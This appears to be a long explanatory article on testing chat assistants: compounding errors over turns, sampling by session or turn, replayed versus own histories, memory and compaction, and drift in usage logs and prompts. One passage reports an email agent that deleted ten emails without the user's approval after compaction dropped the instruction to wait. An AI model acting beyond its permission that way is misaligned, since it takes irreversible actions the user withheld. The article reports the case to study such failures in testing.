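A more familiar calculation treats errors at each step as independent. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the calculation's two assumptions: accuracy per step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and one error ruins the task. A model can then complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s, where p is its accuracy per step. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

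The 0.37 is the chance of a perfect run, while Tε and T²ε refer to the expected number or cost of mistakes. With independent errors, the expected number is still only Tε, or one mistake in 100 steps. If this model were right, late turns would hardly need testing, because developers could measure p on first turns and use it to calculate the chance of a perfect run of any length. T²ε growth arises when p falls after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use the independent model only for illustration. In their experiments, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the history contained the models' own errors.

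Errors can also accumulate more slowly than the independent model predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If a text has ten of these context-dependent tokens, each with a 5% chance of error, and errors elsewhere are negligible, it is correct about 60% of the time whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. The paper bases this model on other people's results and does not fit it to a benchmark, so it is better evidence against the coin-toss assumption than for any particular rate of decay.

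### How far the T²ε result applies to chat

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to dialogue. It compares the model that wrote the logged conversations with a model trained on them. The mismatch between the two models' histories at any turn is at most the sum of the differences between their replies at earlier turns. Suppose that, given the same history, the total variation distance between their replies is 0.05 at each turn. Nine replies precede the tenth turn, so the histories there can differ by up to 0.45. By the bound in the previous section, a score on the logged tenth-turn histories could be wrong by up to 45 points. By turn 21 the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the error.

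One example is a math tutor that makes a small logical error in its first reply. The student points out the error or gets confused, and the conversation no longer resembles the expert tutoring sessions in the training data. A model trained only on flawless sessions has had no training in recovering from an error.

Chat differs from the theorem's setting in important ways. A question usually has many acceptable replies, so a reply that differs from the logged one is often not a mistake. Users also correct errors, which makes recovery easier than in a driverless car. But a car that returns to the middle of its lane is back in a state the demonstrator visited. A mistake in a conversation stays in the text, even after the conversation moves on, unless something removes it. The theorem is therefore a reason to test late turns, but it can't predict how many mistakes a chatbot will make at turn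 50.

Coding agents give some direct evidence that different models' histories diverge. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two smaller agents trained to imitate it. They ran each model 50 times on ten software problems, converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured the distance between the models' histories. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly. Random subsets of Claude's own runs stayed close to one another, so the growth wasn't just ordinary variation between runs.

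This measures how far the inputs move, not how much quality drops. A good enough model can recover from a bad history. In one of Lauffer and colleagues' examples, a weaker agent failed for 29 turns to find a bug, and a stronger model then took over the same history and fixed it.

### Sampling by session or by turn

Late turns can make up most of a product's use and still be almost absent from its test set. Suppose a log contains 90 sessions of 2 turns and 10 sessions of 50 turns, for a total of 680 turns. Each long session has 40 turns after the tenth, so these late turns make up 400 of the 680, or about 59%. A test set of opening messages would include none of them, because it would draw only on the 100 first turns, which are about 15% of the log.

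Now suppose the assistant gives a good reply on 95% of turns up to the tenth and on 70% of later ones. Short sessions then average 95% and long ones 75%. The overall score depends on what the developers count:

| What counts equally | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every opening message | | 95% |
| Every session | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% | 93% |
| Every turn | (280 × 95% + 400 × 70%) / 680 | 80% |

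All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company that wants to know how the typical session goes should count by session, which gives 93%. To find out how many of its replies are bad, it should count by turn, which gives 80%. The figure by turn is lower because the longest tenth of sessions produces nearly three quarters of the replies.

The choice also affects precision. Suppose developers have a much larger log with the same proportions. If they draw 1,000 sessions and then one random turn from each, about 80 of those turns come after the tenth turn of their session, and Hoeffding's margin on them is about ±15 points. If they draw 1,000 turns at random from the whole log, about 588 are late, and the margin is about ±5.6 points. The smaller margin requires the late turns to come from different sessions. In the log of 100 sessions, all 400 late turns come from ten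 conversations, and if each conversation goes uniformly well or badly, those turns provide little more information than ten independent cases.

### Whether a few features of the history are enough

Even a developer who samples by turn can collect only a tiny fraction of possible histories. Suppose every turn is one of 15 kinds of exchange, for example five kinds of request combined with three kinds of reply. A test set could easily cover the 225 possible two-turn histories, but there are 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, ten-turn histories. A million test conversations would cover at most one in 577,000 of those.

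This count overstates the difficulty, because most of those paths rarely or never occur and many histories may have the same effect on the next reply. Perhaps all that matters is the topic (five kinds), the length of the conversation (four ranges), whether an earlier reply contains a mistake, and whether the user has corrected the assistant. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations, and 8,000 test cases would cover each 100 times.

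Spencer and colleagues proved a formal version of this reply for imitation learning. If the learner never visits any state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, the extra cost is at most TCuε. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate, u = 3 and C = 5, that is at most 15, compared with 100 under the T²ε bound. C is finite only if the demonstrator sometimes visits every state the learner can reach. This condition can't realistically hold if each state is a complete transcript, but it may well hold if the states are 80 combinations of features.

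Developers can test whether their features are enough by collecting pairs of histories that match on every feature but otherwise differ, then comparing how well the model replies to each. A gap larger than chance would mean that an important feature is missing. They would need to repeat the check on new logs and with each new model, because a feature that has no effect on one model's replies may make another's worse.

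*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a related design, in which a model works on a stock-keeping problem over several turns. In one condition, the model at turn 8 receives the full transcript, including its earlier answers, right or wrong. In another, it receives only turn 8 and a verified line giving the current stock of the part in question. If the answers are equally good in both conditions, that line captures what mattered in the history. If the model does worse with the transcript, something else in the transcript is affecting it.

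Evidence from chat partly supports the reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, models with a shortened history often did about as well as models with the full one, because many follow-up messages contain enough instruction to be answered on their own. An LLM judge did the grading, though it agreed with human graders at least 90% of the time. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 test conversations. Final scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

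A few replies can be decisive even when the average effect is small. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse over several turns than with the whole task in one message, and replaced one of its earlier replies at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 64% of the conversations had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. The relevant part of a history may well be small, but developers need to know which part it is before they can build a test set around it.

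### Own history and borrowed history

The usual way to include late turns in a fixed test set is to replay stored conversations and grade the next reply. The earlier replies in those conversations normally come from another model. Replaying real conversations keeps the users' wording, typing errors, changes of subject and session length, but it leaves out the mistakes the new model would have made earlier and the users' reactions to them.

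How much this can matter is clear from a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues recount. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, and it errs with probability ε when that previous item is correct. Running on its own outputs for T steps, it makes this many mistakes on average:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

A program that continues the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 by flipping the last digit it wrote can make one slip and then get every later digit wrong until a second slip corrects the sequence. With an error rate of ε = 1% per digit, it makes about 29 mistakes on average over T = 100 digits, although a test that supplied the correct previous digit every time would predict 1.

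*CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that call software functions during a conversation, warns of a similar effect in its own scores. It gives the model a correct conversation history at every turn. The model can pick up the style of the correct replies and learn from them which function to call next, which may inflate its scores on later turns. A history the model didn't write can also lower its scores unfairly, when it contains mistakes the model would never have made.

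Evaluators can instead replay a user's recorded messages in order and let the new model write every reply. The history then contains the new model's own replies, but the user's messages still respond to the old model's. If the old model offered two pairs of shoes and the new one offers only one, the recorded message "the second pair, please" makes no sense. Li and colleagues regenerate replies this way in some of their experiments and state that the results exclude any later adaptation by the user.

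A user simulator can react to the new model, but it introduces its own error. The bound that Wang and colleagues proved for dialogue also applies to simulators, so small differences between simulated and real users add up quadratically over the turns. Their example is a simulator that praises a badly flawed edit that a real user would have rejected.

| Method | User's messages | Earlier replies | Does the user react to the tested model? |
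|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of one reply | real | borrowed | no |
| Replay of all user messages | real | own | no |
| User simulator | simulated | own | yes, as well as the simulator can |
| Real use | real | own | yes |

In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants remember facts about a simulated user that change over a long series of conversations. To see how the source of the conversations affects scores, they tested each system once in its own conversations and once with histories from GPT-4.1. A memory score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect memory. The ranking of plain language models mostly held. Claude Sonnet 4 came first both times, with 0.336 in its own conversations and 0.339 with the borrowed histories, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from third place (0.269) to fifth (0.204). GPT-4.1 scored 0.244 both times, as expected, because the borrowed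 histories were its own.

The order changed more when Cheng and colleagues compared ten memory setups that all used the same model. The setup that scored highest in its own conversations (0.291) came fourth with borrowed ones (0.253). Several of the gaps between scores are small, and the test used only 20 simulated users, so some of the reordering may be noise. Still, a developer who tuned the memory on borrowed conversations would have picked a different setup.

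### Memory, tool results and automatic summaries

So far we have treated the transcript as the model's entire input, but many assistants also save notes about a user and bring them into later sessions. Cheng and colleagues describe such an assistant as taking in a message and its current memory, then producing a reply and an updated memory. In the formula for histories, M(r | h) becomes M(r | h, m), where m is the memory. A test that covers a single session usually starts with m empty, but a customer who has used the shop for a year arrives with notes from dozens of conversations, and some of those notes are out of date. In *AMemGym*, all the plain language models scored above 80% when they received the correct facts directly. As the conversations accumulated, most fell below half of that score.

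Tool results add another hidden difference. The right reply to "Where is my parcel?" depends on what the order database returns, so a fixed test set has to freeze that result along with the question. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results once the conversation passes a certain length. At turn 40, the user may then refer to a file that the agent read at turn 5 but no longer has in its context.

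Automatic summaries, or compaction, change the history most. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does it. When the token count crosses a threshold below the context window limit, Codex sends the whole conversation to the model with a standing request to summarize it. It then warns the user that accuracy can fall in long sessions and after repeated summaries. Most popular agents work similarly. If the summary leaves something out, the omission affects every later turn.

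*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of an email assistant. The user asks which emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. Then compaction drops the instruction and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. A test that covered only the first few turns would have missed this failure.

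Developers can include compaction in a test. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, supports several kinds, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains. But the test can still miss failures if its tasks are unlike real sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens barely changed the task scores of models with a context window of 1 million tokens. Agents can reread a file that the summary leaves out, but not an instruction that the user gave only in conversation. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. To catch this failure, a test needs rules that appear only in the conversation and a session long enough for the agent to summarize them.

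## What usage logs show about changing prompts

Besides changing within a conversation, inputs drift over months, and several companies have published studies of their own logs that measure this slower change.

### How the mix of requests has moved

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. They took one message from each and had a language model sort it by topic, so that no human read it. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because many messages are hard to interpret alone. In their made-up example, a user asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes only "10 more".

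| Topic | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | −7 |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | +5 |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% | +4 |

The gains add up to 19 points, so the total variation distance between the two topic mixes is 0.19. The effect on a test score depends on which topics changed. If a system passed 95% of messages on the topics that became rarer and 85% of messages on the topics that replaced them, its score would fall by 1.9 points.

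The purpose of the messages changed even more. In June 2024, 53% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work. A year later, 73% were. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but non-work messages grew eightfold. A test set made only of workplace tasks would have matched the purpose of about half of ChatGPT's messages in June 2024 and about a quarter a year later.

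The users changed too. Soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, about 80% of active users whose first names suggest a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, 48% did. But newcomers don't explain most of the shift away from work-related messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had signed up early also sent a growing share of non-work messages, which stayed close to the average for all users. A developer who kept sampling the same early users would therefore have seen much the same drift.

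The mix of conversations on Claude's chat website changed noticeably in three months, according to *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index reports on how people use Claude. Between November 2025 and a week in February 2026, coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The share made up by each period's ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%, so a test built on November's top ten would have covered at most 19% of February's conversations. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample, though. A change in how common familiar tasks are is easier for a test set to handle, because importance weights can correct for it.

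Programming seems to be shrinking in some logs and growing in others. Technical help's share of ChatGPT messages fell by more than half, and programming made up only 4.2% of messages over the whole period. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late in the year. The data come from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of models. OpenRouter's staff wrote the study with the investment firm a16z, so these are a vendor's own figures.

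The 11% starting point in the OpenRouter data is doubtful because the study elsewhere dates its topic labels only from May 2025. The labels are also based on only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, or roughly 250 tokens, while the average prompt is over 6,000 tokens long. In addition, the percentages are shares of tokens rather than requests. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, so if programming accounts for half of all tokens, it accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of requests.

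Even so, both trends are probably real. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming has moved from the ChatGPT website to the API and to coding agents, and Anthropic describes the same shift from its own chat website. So a coding benchmark may now represent a model's chat website traffic less well than it used to, and the same model's developer traffic better. Because drift differs between products, public figures about "AI use" can't replace a company's own logs.

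Microsoft's study of its Copilot chatbot covers more conversations but gives less precise results. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, excluding accounts that belong to organizations. Programming was much more common in January than in September, while questions about society, culture and history became more common. They suggest that existing users found new uses and that newer users were less technical. Twenty combinations of topic and purpose appeared in the monthly top ten on desktop, compared with 11 on phones. However, the study reports ranks, not shares, and a tiny change in a topic's share can make it drop several places.

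### Weekly and seasonal cycles

Some changes in usage reverse by themselves. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This rise is about twice the change in personal use between November and February. A developer who compared a test set drawn on a Tuesday with Saturday's messages would find a large drift that would disappear by Monday.

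Shorter peaks are easier to miss. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If they were 0.5% of messages in May, a random test set of 1,000 messages from that month would include about five. On April 14, when the most people relied on the answers, they would be about 4% of messages. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m.

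Topics also vary by device. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that work and careers were the leading topic on desktop computers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while health and fitness led on phones at every hour. If a company collected its test set from the desktop version and then most of its growth came from phones, the set would contain too few health questions even if nobody changed their habits.

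Cycles also make it hard to identify a trend from two dates. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework on Claude to students being on winter break in February, so part of it should reverse when they return. Copilot users asked less about science and languages over the summer. Comparing the same month in successive years, as with the June figures for ChatGPT, avoids most of this problem.

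### Longer prompts and fewer human messages

The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, while the average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Programming caused most of the growth in prompts. Requests about code often exceed 20,000 tokens, while Aubakirova and colleagues describe prompt length in other categories as relatively flat. A test set of short questions would therefore have become less representative of coding requests, but not necessarily of other requests.

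These lengths are per request, and a request usually contains the conversation so far. A longer request can come from a longer conversation, a larger pasted file or more tool results, and token counts alone don't show which. The cause matters for testing because a developer can imitate a pasted file in a first-turn test, but a long conversation contains the model's own earlier replies.

Message counts can also understate how much happens in a session. For people writing a blog post or article with Claude, Anthropic found a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. An agent can take many steps on its own after one prompt, and its history grows with every file it reads and every draft it writes. Such a session can therefore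 be harder to represent in a fixed test set than its single prompt suggests, and a test that samples by user message would cover only the first of those steps.

### Why releasing a model changes its inputs

A new feature can create demand that doesn't appear in earlier logs. Requests involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features. Their share later fell from its peak but stayed well above its old level. Image requests would have made up a very small part of a random sample of messages frozen a few months earlier, however large the sample.

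New users also write differently. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt. People who had used Claude for a year longer wrote prompts that needed almost one more year of schooling, and they used it less for personal matters. Yet the average across all conversations fell from 12.2 years to 11.9 between November and February. One likely reason is that an influx of casual users lowered the average by more than any learning by existing users raised it.

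The same report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 when they also accounted for factors such as the model, the purpose and the country. So a test set written by experienced users may overstate how well newcomers will do, even if it covers the right tasks. Experience may not be the cause of the gap, since early adopters differ from later ones in other ways, and people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it.

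Products can also change prompts before a model receives them. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 uses GPT-4 to rewrite the user's prompt and add detail. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to image generators. The researchers could not switch the rewriting off, so for one group they added an instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone. GPT-4 still changed some prompts. On a similarity scale where 100 means no change, the altered prompts in this group averaged 61, compared with an average of 44 in the group with ordinary rewriting. An update to a rewriting step like this would change the image model's inputs even if every user typed the same words as before.

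Users also adapt to what a model can do. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user grew in every sign-up cohort of ChatGPT users. They attribute this both to better models and to people slowly discovering uses for abilities the models already had. The two are hard to separate in usage logs because they happen at the same time.

This creates a problem for anyone testing a new model before release. The office assistant described earlier passes 95% of short questions and 70% of long tasks, or 90% overall when long tasks make up 20% of requests. Its developers build a better version that passes 97% of short questions and 80% of long tasks. With the old mix of requests, it passes 93.6% overall. After release, users notice that it handles long tasks better and bring it more of them, until long tasks make up half of all requests and the overall pass rate falls to 88.5%.

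The new version is better at both kinds of request, as the frozen test shows, even though the logs show that a larger share of replies now fails. Users have gained from the change, because the assistant now completes 400 long tasks per 1,000 requests, up from 140. A manager who saw only the overall pass rate might reverse a good update.

Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form in 2020, under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if using it changes what it is trying to predict. Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs that arrives when that model is in use. A test on existing traffic measures

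average loss of the new model on D(θ old)

but what the developers will get after release is

average loss of the new model on D(θ new)

Nobody can sample from D(θ new) until some users have the new model, because the model changes which conversations people start. The previous section described the same difficulty within a conversation, where a model's replies change the messages that follow.

Developers often respond by retraining on the latest inputs after each release. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on one model if the inputs change little enough when the model changes and if the loss function has a suitably simple shape. That model is the best one for the inputs its own use produces, but a different model might do better overall by attracting different inputs. If the inputs respond strongly to changes in the model, retraining may never settle. Large language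 models don't meet the theorem's condition on the loss function, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular chatbot's traffic will stabilize. But the definition applies to any model whose users react to it.

### An experiment with old prompts and new ones

Company logs show that prompts change but give little evidence about whether the change harms quality. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tried to measure both in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a collection of chats from April 2023 to May 2024 whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 English conversations and used only the first prompt and reply of each, so the study doesn't cover drift in later turns.

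They divided the prompts in three ways:

- **By time.** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months.
- **By user group.** They treated each internet address as a user and grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. This gave eight groups with enough data.
- **By place.** They used nine cities and states, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

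Then they fine-tuned, or further trained, three small open models on the WildChat prompts and replies. The models were Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which have between about 7 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning each one separately on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models trained on prompts that did not match the later test.

Each of the 192 pairings compares one of these mismatched models with a matched model. For example, the mismatched model might be trained on prompts from Tokyo and the matched model on prompts from California, and both then answer 100 new prompts from California. GPT-4o judged which reply was better or called a tie. The 192 pairings across three starting models produced 57,600 comparisons.

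### How MAUVE measures a change in prompts

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how much the two sets of prompts in each pairing differed. Their main measure was MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text.

First, a language model turns every prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content. An algorithm then groups similar prompts into clusters. Each set of prompts can now be described by the share of its prompts in each cluster, written p for the old prompts and q for the new ones.

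Next, MAUVE mixes the two sets in varying proportions. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the mixture is r = λp + (1 − λ)q. The distance from p to the mixture is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over the clusters:

KL(p‖r) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

KL(p‖r) measures how far p is from the mixture r, and KL(q‖r) does the same for q. Each is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In the usual version of MAUVE, each λ gives a point with the coordinates exp(−5 · KL(q‖r)) and exp(−5 · KL(p‖r)). As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and the score is the area under it. Identical sets score 1, and sets with almost nothing in common score close to 0.

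If the office assistant's prompts fell into only two clusters, short questions and long tasks, a move from an 80/20 mix to a 50/50 mix would give a MAUVE score of about 0.88. The two mixes overlap by 70%, so the score isn't a percentage of overlap.

Real samples never match perfectly, so Seegmiller and Preum needed a baseline. They drew 72 pairs of random samples from the whole English collection and got an average of 0.96. All their real comparisons averaged much lower:

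| What differs between the prompts | Pairings | Average MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The three outcomes add up to slightly less than 100% in each row.

The scores for time fell further as the gap between training and testing grew. To see what had changed, Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of difference. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit rules about format. An early user asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one gave detailed instructions for writing prompts for an image generator. They picked prompts to show the contrast, so these readings suggest what changed but not how common each change was.

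Some of the distance between places may come from language. One of the sample prompts from Paris is in French, even though the researchers had restricted the data to English.

### What the 73% loss rate means

The study's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost. It doesn't measure how much quality fell or how many answers were wrong. A model could lose every comparison by a small margin and still give an acceptable answer to every prompt.

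The 73% also averages very different results. When the mismatch was in time, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Its loss rate excluding ties was about 54%, which is close to even. Some pairings were less even. On prompts from month 7, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons against one trained on months 0 to 7, won 30% and tied 15%. When the mismatch was between user groups or between places, the mismatched model almost never won.

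The measured size of a shift was a poor guide to the harm. User groups had the smallest of the three shifts by MAUVE, but their loss rate was about twice the rate for time. User groups also ranked last on three other measures of text difference. One of these, perplexity, measures how poorly a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones. By that measure, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than random samples.

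The size of a shift was more informative when comparing shifts of the same kind. Models trained on older data tended to lose more often as the gap in time grew. A model trained on Tokyo's prompts and tested on California's, one of the closest pairs of places, lost 77% of comparisons, below the average of 88% for places. But that pair had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, where the loss rate was only 44%. A developer therefore can't use the loss rate at a given MAUVE score in one setting to predict the loss rate in another.

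The experiment's design explains part of the contrast between time and the other two factors, user group and place. In the time comparisons, the matched model was trained on all months up to the test month, including those used to train the mismatched model. Because their training was similar, the two models were likely to perform similarly. Different user groups and places have separate prompts, so the models in those comparisons had less in common.

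Repeated prompts may also have helped the matched models. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but found that heavy users often fill in the same template repeatedly. If one user's template appears in both the training and test prompts for a group, the matched model is tested on requests nearly identical to ones it was trained on. A real product may well get this benefit from training on its own users' prompts, but the benefit is narrower than a general skill at serving a kind of user.

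A result of 88 to 1 is surprisingly lopsided for two copies of the same starting model that both learned to imitate OpenAI's replies. There is no loss rate for random splits to compare it with. Two models trained on different random samples of the same prompts should each win about as often as the other. Without that check, it is hard to tell how much of the 88% comes from the shift in prompts and how much from something else in the procedure.

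### What follows for test sets

Seegmiller and Preum made the training data stale and kept the test data fresh. A fixed test set has the opposite problem, because the test data get older while the model stays the same or improves. To study that problem directly, researchers would have to give one model old and new prompts, grade both sets by the same standard and compare the scores. A loss rate against another model doesn't provide that comparison, because a model can lose to a better-matched model on new prompts and still score higher on them than on old ones if the new prompts are easier.

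The distance measurements do apply to test sets, because MAUVE compares two sets of prompts regardless of their use. A test set drawn at random from the first few months of WildChat would have been as far from later prompts as the training sets were. This is good evidence that a random sample of real prompts becomes less representative within a year. It also fits Williams and colleagues' finding that recent traffic gave better forecasts than WildChat.

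In this experiment, the ranking of two models also depends on where the test prompts came from. The 72 pairings of places include every pair in both directions. For example, a model trained on prompts from Paris and one trained on prompts from Moscow are compared on prompts from each city. The model trained on local prompts usually does better. The same is true of the user groups. If these results hold up against a random-split check, a company that picks a model using prompts from its heaviest users could pick the wrong one for everyone else.

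This applies most clearly to small models with narrow training. Each model in the experiment learned from at most 10,000 prompts, far fewer than a leading general-purpose chatbot does. A model trained on prompts from many kinds of users and many countries should be less sensitive to such differences, but the experiment didn't test one.

### How developers detect drift

The simplest check is to compare counts. A developer sorts the messages from two periods into topics and asks whether the difference in a topic's share is larger than chance would produce. This is a two-sample test. For samples of n messages each, with shares p₁ and p₂ and an average share of p̄, the test statistic is

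z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2 · p̄ · (1 − p̄) / n)

Chance alone gives a z beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the online shop receives 100,000 messages a month, and billing questions rise from 5.0% to 5.3% of them. Then z is about 3.0, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 400 comparisons. The drift is almost certainly real, but it has little effect on the assistant's overall pass rate. In the March test, the assistant answered 95% of delivery questions and 50% of billing questions correctly. If the extra billing questions replace delivery questions, the overall pass rate falls by 0.14 percentage points.

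A smaller shop with 200 messages a month can instead miss a change that matters. If its billing questions double from 5% to 10%, z is 1.9, just short of the threshold for an alarm, yet the pass rate falls by more than 2 points. A two-sample test's result depends on the number of messages as well as the size of the change, so developers who want to know whether a change matters should also estimate its effect on the score.

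Counting topics can't reveal changes that the topics don't describe. A more general method is the classifier mentioned earlier, which learns to tell old prompts from new ones. The developer labels each prompt by period, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If the test prompts are split evenly between the periods and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test prompts, an accuracy above about 52.6% would be unlikely by chance.

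Developers can also use the classifier's accuracy to estimate the size of the drift. The best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between old and new prompts. When the office assistant's requests move from an 80/20 mix of short questions and long tasks to 50/50, the distance is 0.3, so the best classifier is right 65% of the time. It guesses "old" for every short question and "new" for every long task, and gets 80% of the old requests and 50% of the new ones right. A real classifier may miss some differences, so apart from sampling error, its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance. Developers can find out what has changed by reading the prompts the classifier most confidently labels as new.

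Measures such as MAUVE have no simple formula for how much scores vary by chance, but developers can estimate this by shuffling. They pool the old and new prompts, split them at random into two groups and calculate the score, then repeat this many times. If the real score is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, the prompts have changed. Seegmiller and Preum's random samples served a similar purpose. Their scores varied by only about 0.01 around 0.96, so an average of 0.54 was far outside what chance would produce.

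These methods can raise false alarms if developers ignore who sent the messages and when. Messages from one user tend to resemble one another, so a single business customer that starts sending an automated template can look like a change in the whole population. Shuffling the data by user rather than by message reduces this problem. Comparing whole weeks keeps developers from mistaking ordinary weekend differences for a trend. A company that tests 24 topics every week at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a week even if nothing changes.

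### Why drift need not lower the score

A classifier can detect differences that have no effect on quality. For example, the shop's app might start adding "Sent from version 5" to every message. The assistant will probably answer as well as before, because the new words don't change what anyone is asking. But a classifier could now tell July's messages from March's perfectly, so the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum. At that distance, the bound in the section on what a test score guarantees puts no limit on how much the error rate could change.

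Drift can also make the inputs easier, as when delivery questions replace billing questions at the shop. ChatGPT's topic mix changed substantially between late 2024 and July 2025, enough to set off an alarm based on topics. Over the same period, Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to look for satisfaction or annoyance in each user's next message. Good interactions went from about three times as common as bad ones to more than four times as common. Satisfaction therefore rose while the topics drifted, but OpenAI also changed its models in those months, so the new mix of topics may not have caused the improvement.

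Correct answers can also change while the prompts stay the same, which is more dangerous. After the shop changes its returns policy, customers may keep asking about returns in the same words and just as often. Every test described here compares prompts with other prompts, so none would detect this concept shift. Somebody has to check a sample of recent replies against the current policy to catch it.

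## Experiments that give the same task in one message or over several

To test whether spreading a request over a conversation makes the answer worse, researchers can keep the task the same and change only whether the user gives it in one message or over several. Usage logs can't show this effect, because people bring different tasks to long conversations than to short ones.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won a Best Paper Award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) provides the code, and several later studies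 reuse the method.

### How to split a task

The tasks came from existing benchmarks that normally use a single message. Four are marked right or wrong: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions and solving school math problems. The other two, captioning a table and summarizing about 20 documents, are scored from 0 to 100. Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each task.

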